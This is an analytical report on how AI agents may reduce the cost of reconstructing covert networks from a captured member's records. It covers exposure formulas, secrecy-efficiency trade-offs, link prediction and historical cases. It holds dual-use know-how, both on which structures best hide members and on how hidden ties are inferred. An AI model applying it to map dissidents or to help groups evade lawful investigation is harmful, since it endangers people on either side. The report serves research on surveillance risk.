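# How AI agents change the cost of reconstructing covert social networks from partial captures

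## Covert networks, captured members and AI agents

A covert network is a group of people who keep their membership, their ties to one another or their joint activity secret. Police forces, intelligence services and sometimes companies or private individuals try to map such networks, and this report calls them all "surveillers". They usually start with a capture, gaining access to what one member knows or holds through arrest, seizure, hacking or an informant. They use this partial information to build a reconstruction, an estimate of who belongs to the network and who is tied to whom.

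Suppose police stop a man at a railway station and find six forged identity cards in his bag. His phone holds a few months of chats and forty contacts, many listed only by a first name or nickname. One chat is about football, and another is about "the photos", which could be passport photos or holiday snaps. The man refuses to talk. Some of the contacts probably help make or deliver the cards, and other people who help are probably not in the phone. The investigator has to decide who else belongs to the network. The phone and the work of tracing the forgers would look much the same whether they sell to fraudsters or supply refugees fleeing a murderous government.

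### The network as a graph

Network analysts represent a group like this as a graph, which lists the people and the ties between them. A tie is a relation between two people, such as a call, a meeting or kinship. A person's degree is the number of ties they have. A hop is one step along a tie, so the arrested man's contacts are one hop away from him and their contacts are two.

*In the Shadow of Silence* (Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen, 2025), a study of missing data in criminal and terrorist networks, represents a network as a table with a row and a column for every listed person. A cell holds 1 if two people have a tie and 0 if they don't. A second table of the same size marks the cells that nobody has observed. This second table matters a great deal after a capture, because a captured man's phone records whom he called but almost nothing about whether two of his contacts know each other.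 An analyst who fills those cells with zeros is recording, without evidence, that the contacts have no tie. Neither table includes people whom nobody has listed, a problem that Januar and colleagues call crucial and intractable and leave aside.

Recall and precision measure how good a reconstruction is. Suppose twenty people work with the arrested man, and after some weeks the investigator names sixteen suspects, twelve of whom really are members. Her recall is the share of true members she has found, which is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Her precision is the share of her names that are correct, which is 12 out of 16, or 75%. She has missed eight forgers and put four innocent people under suspicion. If she expanded the list to forty names and caught eighteen of the twenty, recall would rise to 90%, but precision would drop to 45%, with twenty-two innocent people on the list. Analysts can score ties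 in the same way. Simple accuracy, the share of all residents classified correctly, would be no use here because in a city of 100,000 an empty list would be about 99.98% accurate.

Both numbers depend on who counts as a member, which is partly the analyst's choice. Diviák (2022), in *Key aspects of covert networks data collection*, describes a study of the "Toronto 18", a Canadian terrorism case in which eighteen people were charged. Those eighteen were mostly from the group's operational side, and its ideological side appeared only when the researchers added 22 uncharged people. A list of the original eighteen would have a recall of 100% if only those charged count as members, but 45% if the other 22 count too. Similarly, the average degree of the 9/11 hijackers is 2.84 if the graph includes only the hijackers and 4.77 if it also includes their associates.

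Which ties the analyst counts also matters. A brother in the arrested man's contact list is tied to him, but kinship is not evidence of forgery, and Diviák warns against treating every relation as cooperation in the crime.

### What makes a network covert

In *Covert networks*, a review of the research, Oliver (2014) prefers one of the oldest definitions, the sociologist Bonnie Erickson's from 1981: "a persisting pattern of relationship which links participants in secret activities". Diviák emphasizes that members want to avoid detection. Neither definition specifies what is secret, or from whom. In *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off*, Crossley, Edwards and colleagues (2012) point out that no network they know of is completely secret and that some covert groups work hard for publicity. Osama bin Laden, for example, was publicly known and regularly released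 video statements, but kept where he lived secret.

A covert group also need not be criminal. Oliver reproduces a scheme in which spies count as covert but legal, and her review includes the British suffragettes, the Provisional IRA, the underground in Auschwitz, the Norwegian wartime resistance and people who helped Jewish refugees during the Second World War. It also covers the Russian mafia in Italy, cocaine and heroin traffickers in New York, companies that conspired in the heavy electrical equipment trade, several terrorist cells, swingers, Freemasons and persecuted minorities. Gerdes uses an equally broad definition in *Illuminating Dark Networks*, where "dark networks" are all hidden groups about which the data are uncertain.

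Most of the research, however, concerns criminals and terrorists, which Oliver attributes to its funders, mainly military and law enforcement bodies. A surveiller can apply the same methods unchanged to a dissident group, but it is much less certain that they would work equally well there, because few researchers have compared different types of covert network.

Secrecy does not necessarily make a network sparse, so a covert network may not have a recognisable shape. The usual measure is density, the share of all possible ties that actually exist, and there are equally reasonable arguments for expecting it to be low or high. It might be low because every tie is a way for one arrest to lead to another. It might be high because people recruit those they already trust, who are often friends of one another, and because close-knit groups are better at keeping members loyal. Crossley and colleagues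 think these arguments address different dangers, since sparse ties limit the damage after somebody is caught, while dense ties make it less likely that anybody is caught in the first place. Tight clusters with few links between them would partly protect against both.

Measured densities of covert networks vary widely. Oliver lists 9% for Ergenekon, an alleged terrorist organisation in Turkey, between 23% and 36% for three business conspiracies, and 43% for a network of the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah. These figures are hard to compare because density falls as a network grows. If each member has four ties, density is about 21% in a network of twenty people and 2% in a network of two hundred, even if the members of both are equally cautious. Crossley and colleagues also complain that nearly everyone who claimed empirical support for sparse structure in political networks was relying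 on one study of the people publicly linked to 9/11. Their own work on the suffragettes did find that density fell as the movement became more covert.

Januar and colleagues conclude that covert networks in general are neither distinctively sparser nor denser than other social networks. Oliver, whom they cite for this, was more cautious and called the difference "debateable". Most social networks are sparse anyway, and few studies compare covert groups with open ones. Even this weaker view means that a surveiller cannot identify a covert group by its network's shape, or assume that a captured member knew only two or three others. The evidence has to come from what people wrote, whom they met and what they did.

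### Four stages of a reconstruction

Reconstruction begins with direct exposure, the share of members or ties that a capture reveals before anyone infers anything. If the forty contacts in the phone include five of the twenty forgers, exposure is 25%, even though the investigator cannot yet tell which contacts are forgers.

Next she has to infer which ties between people on her list are missing, and which people are missing from the list. She may suspect, for example, that two contacts who never appear together in the phone both deal with the same printer, whose name she does not have.

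The surveiller then chooses the next person to examine. Examining someone takes time and often legal permission, so every surveiller has an examination budget, the number of people they can examine. A bad choice uses part of that budget on someone outside the network, such as a member's dentist. The choices also affect what the surveiller sees later, because Diviák notes that surveillance can spread from the first suspects to the people connected with them.

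The remaining stage is reading records and linking identities. Somebody has to go through the chats, call lists and case files and work out whether a nickname in one record and a full name in another belong to the same person. This stage is described last only for convenience. A real investigation repeats the stages many times, and all of them involve reading, because an investigator cannot infer a tie from a conversation that nobody has read.

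### What an AI agent can do, and how to measure it

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search and databases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that it works with little to no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, gives a nearly identical definition. Both mention that an agent can hand parts of a task to other agents, which is relevant when the task involves ten thousand messages.

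An agent can do almost all the work of reading and linking. Inference and the choice of the next person already rely partly on formulas that an ordinary computer can run in seconds. An agent can also prepare the data, run the calculation and weigh the result against what a message says. Direct exposure usually needs a person to make the arrest, seize the phone or win over the informer. Software can achieve it only by hacking, which developers already test for separately as a cyber capability.

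Computers were extracting networks from text well before language models, but the process needed a lot of human work. Gerdes describes a project by Michael Kenney and Stephen Coulthart that used a program called AutoMap to study al-Muhajiroun, an Islamist activist network. AutoMap depended on "thesauri", lists that match different expressions for the same thing to a single term. Analysts who knew the subject had to build these lists by hand, which shifted much of the labour from reading to list-making, and the method failed when they spent too little time on them.

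In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) separates surveillance, which records where people went and whom they talked to, from spying, which records what they said. Computers made surveillance cheap decades ago, but spying stayed expensive because a person still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Schneier expected AI to take over that labour. One of his examples is a simple network reconstruction, which finds someone who gives similar instructions to several people and then finds the people to whom they pass those instructions on. The essay is a forecast and reports no test. Schneier was also thinking of governments and companies that have everybody's conversations on file. An investigator with one phone has far less to read, so automated reading helps her less, at least at first.

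Testing such a forecast means measuring uplift, which is how much better, faster or more cheaply a surveiller does a task with an AI system than with the best tools otherwise available. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers use the word to mean a gain in human capability that may create risk, while researchers who study human performance use it to mean any measurable gain. The word also implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always support. For example, an investigator with an agent might name more people but also get more of them wrong.

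The measured uplift from an AI agent depends heavily on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as a comparison with a relevant baseline, such as internet access without AI. For police, the fair baseline is an analyst with ordinary investigative software, because a comparison with pencil and paper would exaggerate the agent's benefit. Suppose that analyst reaches 60% recall in forty hours, and an analyst with an agent reaches the same recall, at the same precision, in four. The agent makes the work ten times faster without improving recall, so a study that measured only recall would find no uplift.

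A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help people do, something that could cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from testing whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception and acquiring weapons. Mapping a hidden group of people is not among them, nor is it among the capabilities named in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

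One likely reason is that the ability looks ordinary. Shevlane and colleagues said their list was incomplete and that they had left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet and understanding text. Reading and linking records requires those skills. The harm comes from combining them and depends on who holds the result, which may be a detective with a warrant or a secret police force with a list of dissidents.

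How much AI agents reduce the cost of surveillance therefore depends on how much of that cost was human labour. Arrests, court orders and informers cost as much as before, but reading may now cost less. A police force could use the savings to examine the same forty contacts more carefully, or to investigate four hundred people instead of forty. A government that once reserved this much effort for armed groups could decide that a banned reading circle is now worth investigating.

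## How much of a network one captured member exposes

A captured member can directly expose only the people they know, so exposure depends on the number and arrangement of ties. In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) studied which structures best balance secrecy against the need to coordinate. They measured secrecy as the share of the network that stays unexposed, on average, after a surveiller detects one member, so one minus this measure is the expected exposure.

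### How many people one capture exposes

Suppose a network has n people and m ties. The surveiller is equally likely to detect any member, and then discovers everyone who has a tie to that member. Detecting someone with degree d exposes d + 1 people, including the member, and leaves n − d − 1 hidden. Each tie adds one to the degree of two people, so all the degrees together add up to 2m. Averaging the hidden share over all members, with the formulas in *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019), gives

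secrecy = (n² − n − 2m) / n².

Expected exposure is therefore (n + 2m) / n². At one hop only the number of ties matters, and rearranging them changes nothing.

In a star of twenty people, one central person has a tie to each of the other nineteen, who have no ties to one another. In a line of twenty, each person knows only the people on either side. A third group of twenty is split into four cells of five. Everyone in a cell knows everyone else in it, and the four cell leaders form a ring, so each leader also knows two other leaders. The star and the line each have 19 ties, and one random capture in either exposes 2.9 people on average (14.5% of the group), including the person captured. The group of cells has 44 ties, ten in each cell and four between leaders, and a capture exposes 5.4 people on average (27%).

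The star and the line differ in how much a capture exposes once the surveiller can also obtain the contacts' records. In the star, everyone is within two hops of everyone else, so any capture exposes the whole group. In the line, a capture exposes at most five people, and on average 23.5% of the group. In the cell network, capturing an ordinary member exposes seven people: the member's own cell and the two other leaders who know its leader. Capturing a leader exposes sixteen. With sixteen ordinary members and four leaders, the average is 8.8 people, or 44% of the group.

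Averages also hide how uneven the risk is. In the star, captures expose an average of 2.9 people at one hop, but nineteen of the twenty possible captures expose just two people and the other exposes all twenty. In the line, every capture exposes two or three people.

This unevenness matters more if central people are easier to detect. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2011), in *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption*, use a version of the measure in which a member's chance of detection is proportional to their degree plus one. The formula becomes

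secrecy = [2m(n − 2) + n(n − 1) − Σd²] / [n(2m + n)],

where Σd² is the sum of the squared degrees. Squaring makes a few very well-connected people count heavily. The centre of the star now has a 34% chance of being the person detected, instead of 5%, and expected exposure jumps from 14.5% to 41%. The line barely changes, at 14.7%, and neither do the cells, at 27.6%. According to *secrecy_graph*, the documentation for a program that calculates these measures, equal chances may be a fair assumption while an operation is starting, but later the more central members are likelier to come to light.

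### Why the best design is either a star or a complete graph

A group whose members had no ties would be very secret but could not do anything, so Lindelauf and colleagues also measure efficiency, which is one divided by the average number of hops between two members. In a complete graph, where everybody knows everybody, the average is one hop and efficiency is 1. The star averages 1.9 hops and has an efficiency of 0.53. The cells have an efficiency of 0.40. The line has an efficiency of only 0.14, because a message travels seven hops on average.

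They then look for the network with the highest product of secrecy and efficiency. The product is higher when the two are balanced, since a network with no secrecy or no efficiency scores zero.

The answer also depends on p, the chance that a surveiller who detects a member also detects any given tie of theirs. The discussion so far has assumed that p is 1. In general, secrecy is (n² − n − 2pm) / n². Lindelauf and colleagues found that as p rises, the best network switches abruptly from a complete graph to a star.

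The reason for the sudden switch takes a little algebra. Let N be the number of possible pairs, n(n − 1)/2. In any network where nobody is more than two hops from anybody else, m pairs are one hop apart and the other N − m pairs are two hops apart. Efficiency is then N / (2N − m), and the product of secrecy and efficiency is proportional to

(N − pm) / (2N − m).

If p is below one half, each added tie raises this fraction, so the group does best by adding every possible tie. Above one half, each added tie lowers it, and the best network is a star, which has the fewest ties that keep everyone within two hops. Networks with longer paths do worse because they are less efficient but no more secret than other networks with the same number of ties. The threshold of one half is the same for groups of any size.

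In a network of twenty people, the complete graph scores higher than the star at p = 0.2 (0.76 against 0.49) but lower at p = 0.8 (0.19 against 0.46). With the same increase in p, one capture is expected to expose 81% of the complete graph instead of 24%, but only 13% of the star instead of 7%.

An AI agent could raise the chance that investigators find each of a captured person's ties. An investigator who has time to read a tenth of the messages on a phone will miss ties mentioned only in the rest. If an agent reads all the messages accurately, exposure increases most for close-knit groups.

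However, Lindelauf and colleagues find that a wheel or a reinforced ring does better than a star if central people are easier to detect. For twenty people, a wheel is a star whose nineteen outer members also form a ring, and it scores 0.35 compared with the star's 0.31. The measure also counts exposure only one hop away, while surveillance that reaches two hops exposes everyone in a star or a wheel.

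### How many ties one capture exposes

*Detrimental network effects in privacy* (Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2023) studies a more general version of the problem, in which a surveiller gains access to several random people and can follow ties for any number of hops. The paper calls the share of people exposed "node-observability" and the share of ties exposed "edge-observability".

Their theorem about people comes from counting the ways to miss someone. Suppose the surveiller captures c people at random, and D other people are within k hops of a member who is not among those captured. That member stays hidden only if all c captures fall among the n − 1 − D people further away. The chance of exposure is therefore

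1 − C(n − 1 − D, c) / C(n − 1, c),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. If too few people are further away to supply all c captures, exposure is certain. Averaging over members and adding the captured people themselves gives the expected share exposed. With one capture and one hop, the result is (n + 2m) / n², exactly what the secrecy measure implies.

If c of a network's n members are captured at random, the probability that a given tie is exposed is 1 − C(n − E, c) / C(n, c), where E is the number of people whose capture would expose the tie within k hops. At one hop, E is always 2, because only the capture of someone at either end of the tie would expose it. The probability therefore depends on n and c but not on the network's structure. With one capture it is 2/n, so one random capture exposes on average 2/n of all ties.

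Capturing one random member of a twenty-person network exposes, on average, 10% of its ties. In a star network, where one member is tied to all the others and there are no other ties, that average combines one possible capture that exposes all nineteen ties with nineteen that expose one tie each. If c of n members are captured at random, the expected share of ties exposed is 1 − (n − c)(n − c − 1) / [n(n − 1)], so six captures would expose, on average, just over half the ties in any group of twenty.

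| Structure | Ties | People exposed, one hop | People exposed, two hops | Ties exposed, one hop | Ties exposed, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 19 | 14.5% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Line | 19 | 14.5% | 23.5% | 10% | 19.5% |
| Four cells | 44 | 27% | 44% | 10% | 32% |

At one hop, the share of ties exposed is 10 per cent in both networks, which is 1.9 ties in the star and 4.4 in the cell network. A denser group therefore exposes more ties even when the share is the same. At two hops, the shares also differ.

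Houssiau and colleagues also measured tie exposure in one month of phone records from 1.4 million people, treating two people as connected if they had called or texted each other at least once. They chose 0.01% of the phones at random, or about 140. At one hop, the formula gives 0.02% of communications exposed. At two hops, which adds everything the contacts of those 140 people sent or received, exposure was 18.6%. At three hops, it was 86.6%.

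The USA PATRIOT Act allowed intelligence agencies to collect phone records up to three hops from a suspect until 2015, when the limit fell to two. Removing one hop reduced the reach of the same 140 phones by more than three quarters, but they still exposed almost a fifth of all communications.

Much of this reach comes from hubs, which are people or phone numbers with very many ties. Houssiau and colleagues compared artificial networks with similar numbers of people and ties, and those with hubs were the most exposed at two and three hops. Networks made of tight local clusters were the least exposed, because following ties kept leading back to the same people. The phone network behaved much like the artificial networks with hubs.

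A hub in phone records is often a business or automated service rather than a person. In a 2016 Stanford study of volunteers' telephone metadata, Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell found that numbers such as voicemail services and telemarketers linked many people who otherwise had no connection. A surveiller who follows ties through a voicemail number collects thousands of names without learning who works with whom.

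The phone results are therefore better evidence of intrusion on a population than of recall of a covert network. Nearly all of the 18.6% would be ordinary people's calls. Each extra hop may reach more members, but it also brings in so many outsiders that a person or program has to sort through them.

Houssiau and colleagues could compare their theorem about people with only one real case. Cambridge Analytica collected Facebook profiles through an app that also took the profiles of each user's friends. From 270,000 installations, the formula predicts 68.0 million exposed American profiles, close to the 70.6 million that Facebook later reported. However, the calculation uses older data on how many friends people had and assumes that the app's users were a random sample.

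### How a real capture differs from the models

A captured phone may reveal ties between other people as well as its owner's. The models count only the captured person's own ties, but a group chat shows who else belongs and often who answers whom. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, in *One-mode projection analysis and design of covert affiliation networks*, accordingly represent each cell as a group instead of a set of pairs. If each of the four cells in the example has a group chat, capturing an ordinary member exposes all ten ties in the cell instead of four, and average tie exposure rises from 10% to 24%. Exposure of people stays at 27%, because the captured member already knew everyone in the chat. If all twenty people shared one chat, any capture would expose them all, no matter how carefully they had limited their private contacts. Sharing a large chat is weaker evidence of a tie, though,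 because some members may never have spoken to each other.

Members also differ in how much they know about their contacts. In the model, a tie fully identifies the contact, but a phone might list that person only by a nickname.

Some members of a covert network can expose far more of it than others. *A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2020) recounts the memoir of a man named Balas, who hid from the authorities in Kolozsvár (now Cluj, Romania) in 1944. He stayed with communist sympathisers who knew very little about the underground party, but he regularly met the secretary of its regional committee, who was in contact with the leadership in Budapest. Capturing one of his hosts would have revealed Balas and perhaps one or two other people, while the secretary could have exposed the regional organisation and a route to the national one.

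Captures are rarely random, but they can favor either well-connected or less connected members. Police who follow ties from one suspect to the next tend to reach well-connected people, because more ties lead to them. But the people who do the visible work are often the easiest to arrest. Crossley and colleagues note that some suffragettes acted on orders from people who did not appear in court with them. They also cite the criminologist Carlo Morselli, who found that leaders of criminal networks avoided having many direct contacts while keeping positions through which others had to communicate. Capturing such a leader might expose fewer people than capturing a talkative subordinate.

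Information from a capture goes out of date. Valdis Krebs's map of the nineteen 9/11 hijackers, which Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2019) reproduce in an earlier version of their paper, has 27 lasting ties and an average distance of 4.75 hops. Temporary meetings added six more ties between distant parts of the network. A phone seized shortly before such a meeting would have revealed a different network from one seized shortly after. Collecting records over a longer period does not solve this. Houssiau and colleagues found that exposure in the phone network rose sharply with the length of observation, but a longer record also contains more ties that people have since dropped.

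### Trading efficiency for secrecy

These models treat the network as fixed, but a group that expects surveillance may change its structure. Economists have studied how a group chooses its structure as a game between the group and its pursuer.

In the game that Bloch and colleagues analyse, a leader designs a network of n people and takes a position in it. The surveiller sees the whole network, but not which position the leader holds, and inspects one person. The surveiller catches the leader if the leader is that person or is directly linked to them. Otherwise, the surveiller removes the inspected person, and the leader keeps only the members they can still reach. The leader wants to avoid capture and keep as many members as possible.

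The best networks for the leader take one of two forms, sometimes with a few people who have no ties. In a ring, each inspection covers three people, so the leader's chance of capture is 3/n. Removing one person leaves the others connected, so a leader who escapes keeps n − 1 people. In the other form, each member of a well-connected core has one contact outside it. The leader hides among these outer people and has a 2/n chance of capture, but removing a core member also cuts off that member's outside contact, leaving n − 2 people.

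With twenty people, the ring gives a 15% chance of capture and nineteen remaining members, and the core network gives a 10% chance and eighteen remaining members. If the leader values every member equally and ignores the personal harm of capture, the two are nearly equal, with the ring keeping 16.15 people on average and the core network 16.2. Any penalty for being caught makes the core network a better choice still. The ring is better only if losing one more member would do disproportionate damage, as it might when a plan needs everyone.

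The leader in this game gives up efficiency for safety, as the trade-off predicts, but the surveiller can see the entire network before choosing whom to inspect, which real investigators cannot. A surveiller with one phone has to reconstruct the network first, and a group can also benefit from making that harder.

Mariagiovanna Baccara and Heski Bar-Isaac's 2008 model concerns who in a criminal group holds incriminating information about whom. Members can use this information to punish betrayal, which makes cooperation safer, but the police also hope to find it. As Bloch and colleagues summarise the results, the best structure for the group depends on how detection works. If a member's risk of detection does not depend on how much the members cooperate, the best network consists of isolated pairs, so one capture exposes at most one other person. If cooperation itself attracts detection, the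 best network has one person as an information hub. An agent that searches messages for signs of coordination seems closer to this second kind of detection, which would make the hub valuable to find.

These models differ on the best structure for a group under pressure, but in most of them ties become riskier as detection becomes more likely.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether covert networks reorganise for secrecy. According to *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization*, al-Qaeda's cells became less dense and communicated less over a decade of pressure, and al-Muhajiroun formed spin-off groups after its leader left Britain. However, the networks behind the Madrid bombings and several attacks in Southeast Asia grew denser as the attacks approached, and seem to have done little to reorganise for secrecy. One explanation in the review is that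 a group that feels safe prefers to spend time and effort on its plans rather than on rearranging ties. *On heterogeneous covert networks* applies Lindelauf and colleagues' framework to the 2002 Bali bombing and reports that it explains most aspects of that network, although some contacts were riskier than others.

### The suffragettes

The British suffragettes are a better test because the same movement became more secretive over time. Until 1912 they generally broke the law to be arrested, since trials and imprisonment brought publicity and sympathy. In 1913 and 1914 they turned to a sustained campaign of arson and bombing and tried to avoid arrest. Under the so-called Cat and Mouse Act of 1913, the government released hunger strikers until they were well enough to return to prison, and some went into hiding.

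Crossley and colleagues used a Home Office file listing 1,992 court appearances by 1,214 people between 1906 and 1914. They recorded a tie between two people who appeared in court together, which meant that the two had taken part in the same action. They divided the campaign into five phases. The table gives their figures, and its last column applies the exposure formula to them. Degree centralisation is 0% when everyone has the same number of ties and 100% in a star network, where every tie runs to one central person.

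| Phase | People | Mean degree | Degree centralisation | Mean hops between connected people | People exposed by one random capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 58 | 48% | 1.73 | 40% |
| 2 | 404 | 57 | 34% | 2.28 | 14% |
| 3 | 175 | 92 | 35% | 1.46 | 53% |
| 4 | 434 | 40 | 23% | 2.40 | 9% |
| 5 (1913–14) | 328 | 9 | 14% | 3.57 | 3% |

In the covert phase (phase 5), members had far fewer ties than in phase 4, nobody was as central, and messages would have had to travel further. The share of people in one connected group fell from 93% to 52%. One random capture would have exposed about ten people, compared with 41 in phase 4. The expected share of ties exposed, which is 2/n for a network of n people, rose slightly from 0.5% to 0.6% because there were fewer people.

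Crossley and colleagues tested the argument that covert groups keep paths short by relying on a central hub. Among the suffragettes, they found longer paths and less centralisation. The network was closer to many small, dense clusters that often had no connection to one another, and they found no sign that the suffragettes had planned this. These findings support the idea that secrecy reduces ties but count against the prediction that a threatened group becomes a star network.

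Part of the change may come from how the file records ties. A mass march on Parliament could put dozens of women in court together, while an arson attack needed only a few. Fewer shared court appearances could reflect a change of tactics as much as a decision to limit contact. The file also omits people who escaped arrest, so it would miss the ties between them and an accomplice who was caught. Crossley and colleagues recognise this problem and add that a crisis of leadership may have left local groups without coordination.

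Among the 75 people who appeared in court both before and during the covert phase, mean degree fell from 10 to 3.3, so the decline was not simply due to newcomers with few ties. The decline could still reflect the change of tactics, which affected experienced activists too. The court file does not cover friendships, money or the network of safe houses, so it cannot show what happened to them. *Dark network resilience in a hostile environment* similarly criticises most studies for not fully accounting for the different kinds of tie between the same people.

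The file also shows how quickly a map of a network can go out of date. Of the 1,213 people in the network, 83% appeared in only one phase. Among people in phase 5 who had been in court before, 86% of their ties to one another were new. An investigator in 1913 with a complete list of earlier co-defendants would have missed most of the partnerships in the arson campaign, even among women the police already knew. Crossley and colleagues had expected a movement in hiding to rely on people who had already worked together.

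### Adapting to cheaper surveillance

If AI agents make ties easier to find, the models suggest that groups that notice will keep fewer of them. The 2019 review includes an estimate for groups in which everyone knows everyone. If a surveiller detects each tie with probability p, such a group is likely to be discovered once it has more than about 1/(2p²) members. Doubling p cuts this threshold to a quarter, from about 50 people at p = 0.1 to about 12 at p = 0.2.

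Real groups cannot easily change their networks to limit what one captured member exposes. The Provisional IRA adopted a cell structure in the 1970s to improve its security, but Crossley and colleagues describe how family and community ties cut across the cells, and how people outside the cells often knew who belonged. Members who stop meeting still know each other, and old records of their ties still exist. By making those records cheaper to read, AI agents make them more useful to a surveiller, even after the group has changed its behaviour.

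Adaptation also depends on the group knowing what the surveiller can do. A group that has not noticed that surveillance has become cheaper will keep too many ties and lose more members to the next capture. One that has noticed may expose fewer people per capture, so results from older networks could overstate what an AI agent would find. But its communication will be slower and its parts will trust each other less. This benefits the public when the group is a bombing cell, but it also means that cheaper surveillance can weaken a banned union or an underground church without another arrest.

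## Inferring members and ties that the records do not show

The forty contacts in the arrested man's phone form 780 pairs, and the phone contains almost nothing about which of those pairs know each other. It also has no entry for the printer who supplies two of the contacts. These gaps need different methods. The investigator can look for missing ties by ranking the 780 pairs from most to least likely to know each other, but she has no such list of candidates for a missing person, who could be anybody in the city.

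### Scoring possible ties

Link prediction scores every pair of people without a recorded tie and treats the highest-scoring pairs as likely ties. The simplest score is the number of contacts the two people share, known as common neighbours. It is based on the observation that people who share many contacts often know each other.

Suppose police know of five people and six ties. Anna has ties to Clara, David and Emil. Boris has ties to Clara and David, who also have a tie to each other. Five people make ten pairs, which leaves four without a recorded tie.

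| Pair | Shared contacts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Boris | Clara, David | 2 |
| Clara and Emil | Anna | 1 |
| David and Emil | Anna | 1 |
| Boris and Emil | none | 0 |

The investigator would look for a tie between Anna and Boris first. The score is not a probability, so she has to pick a cut-off. A lower cut-off will include more true ties and more false ones.

Other scores refine the count. "Resource allocation" counts each shared contact as 1 divided by that contact's degree, because two people who use the same busy shopkeeper need not know each other. Anna and Boris share two contacts of degree 3, so they score 1/3 + 1/3. The Katz index also counts longer routes between two people, but multiplies each route's weight by a small number, β, once for every hop. Boris and Emil have no shared contact, but two three-hop routes connect them, so their Katz score is at least 2β³ instead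 of zero.

Link prediction helps little when the investigator has only one phone. As far as its call list shows, any two of the forty contacts have only the arrested man in common, so all 780 pairs score 1. A group chat would distinguish some of the pairs. Without one, the investigator needs records from several people before link prediction becomes useful.

### Seventeen predictions from Italian wiretaps

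*Link Prediction in Criminal Networks* (Berlusconi, Calderoni and colleagues, 2016) examines Operation Oversize, a 2000–2006 investigation of a drug-trafficking group from the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. Court documents provided three versions of a network of 182 people. The wiretap records contained 247 ties, the arrest warrant 189 and the final judgment 113.

The authorities left 58 of the wiretap ties out of the warrant, mostly ties between people who had spoken only once or twice. Berlusconi and colleagues reasoned that if dropped ties had low scores, a high score might point to a tie that the police had missed. Pairs with a wiretap tie shared 0.79 contacts on average, while the 58 dropped pairs shared 0.40. Fewer than 1% of random selections of 58 ties had a lower average.

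That argument is rather indirect, because the people in the dropped pairs had spoken to each other. A low score therefore marked a tie that was unimportant to the case, not one that didn't exist. The pairs who had never spoken on a tapped line are a more useful comparison. They shared only 0.12 contacts on average, and a pair without a recorded tie outscored a pair with one in 19.7% of comparisons.

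With a cut-off of three shared contacts, the method predicted 17 missing ties among 16,224 possible pairs. It would have predicted 100 with a cut-off of two and only 3 with a cut-off of four. Berlusconi and colleagues report a "reliability" of about 90% for the 17 predictions, but that figure is the share of recorded ties that scored below the cut-off, not the share of predictions that were right.

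The same figures do show that the score is informative. About 25 recorded ties must have reached the cut-off, so roughly 42 pairs had three or more shared contacts, and about 60% of those pairs had a recorded tie, compared with 1.5% of all pairs. The figures also suggest low recall, because this cut-off would fail to find nine out of ten missing ties if they resemble recorded ones.

Berlusconi and colleagues then searched the court documents for signs of the 17 predicted ties and judged 16 of them likely. Some of the evidence is good. For example, two drug dealers had never spoken to each other on a tapped line, but one had told a third member about the other's arrest. Other evidence nearly repeats the prediction. The researchers concluded that three retailers probably knew each other because they worked in the same province and bought from the same wholesalers, which amounts to saying that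 they had contacts in common.

The method also linked those three retailers to a trafficker who supplied them through subordinates. He may have known them personally, but a careful trafficker uses subordinates to avoid meeting retailers. Counting shared contacts can't distinguish a hidden tie between two people from a connection that runs only through go-betweens.

The researchers knew which pairs they were checking, and they did not run the same search on randomly chosen pairs. As a partial control, they had 12 other ties that resource allocation predicted, and they found no strong evidence in the documents for any of them. Resource allocation favours pairs joined by a single intermediary with few other ties. A shared contact with no other ties adds 0.5 to the score, whereas three shared contacts with ten ties each together add only 0.3. The Katz index and a more elaborate method based on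 the whole network gave largely the same predictions as the simple count. Berlusconi and colleagues say they could not verify the ties conclusively, so 16 out of 17 is best read as the share of predictions that looked plausible.

### What happens when a person is missing

Ficara, Cavallaro and colleagues (2021), in *Criminal Networks Analysis in Missing Data scenarios through Graph Distances*, compared the damage from missing ties with that from missing people. They used nine criminal networks, including three from Oversize and two from an investigation of Sicilian Mafia clans, one of meetings and one of phone calls. They deleted up to 10% of the ties at random, repeated this 100 times, and measured how closely the result resembled the full network on a scale where 1 means identical. In a separate experiment, they deleted all the ties of randomly chosen people, as if the police had known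 their names but never managed to investigate them.

Deleting 2% of ties left the similarity at 0.8 or higher, while deleting the ties of 2% of the people cut it to about 0.2. Ficara and colleagues conclude that missing a few calls hardly matters, but that overlooking a few suspects can produce a very different network.

The gap is surprisingly large, given that a random 2% of people account for only about 4% of the ties and that deleting 10% of ties at random lowered the similarity by only about 30%. Losing all of one person's ties may do more damage than losing scattered ties because it can cut off everyone who was linked to the rest of the network only through that person. The similarity measure, which compares how strongly each pair is connected through the whole network, may also be unusually sensitive to this kind of loss. The direction of the result is believable, but its size is hard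 to interpret, partly because the measure does not translate into recall or precision.

Counting common neighbours cannot recover the ties of a person who has none on record, because that person shares no recorded contacts with anyone and every possible tie scores zero. *Reconstructing Sparse Multiplex Networks with Application to Covert Networks* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses several kinds of tie at once. A multiplex network has one layer for each kind of tie, such as phone calls, kinship or joint offences, with the same people in every layer.

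Their method starts with a guess at everyone's degree in each layer. It turns the degrees into tie probabilities with the formula

probability of a tie = dᵢdⱼ / (2m − 1),

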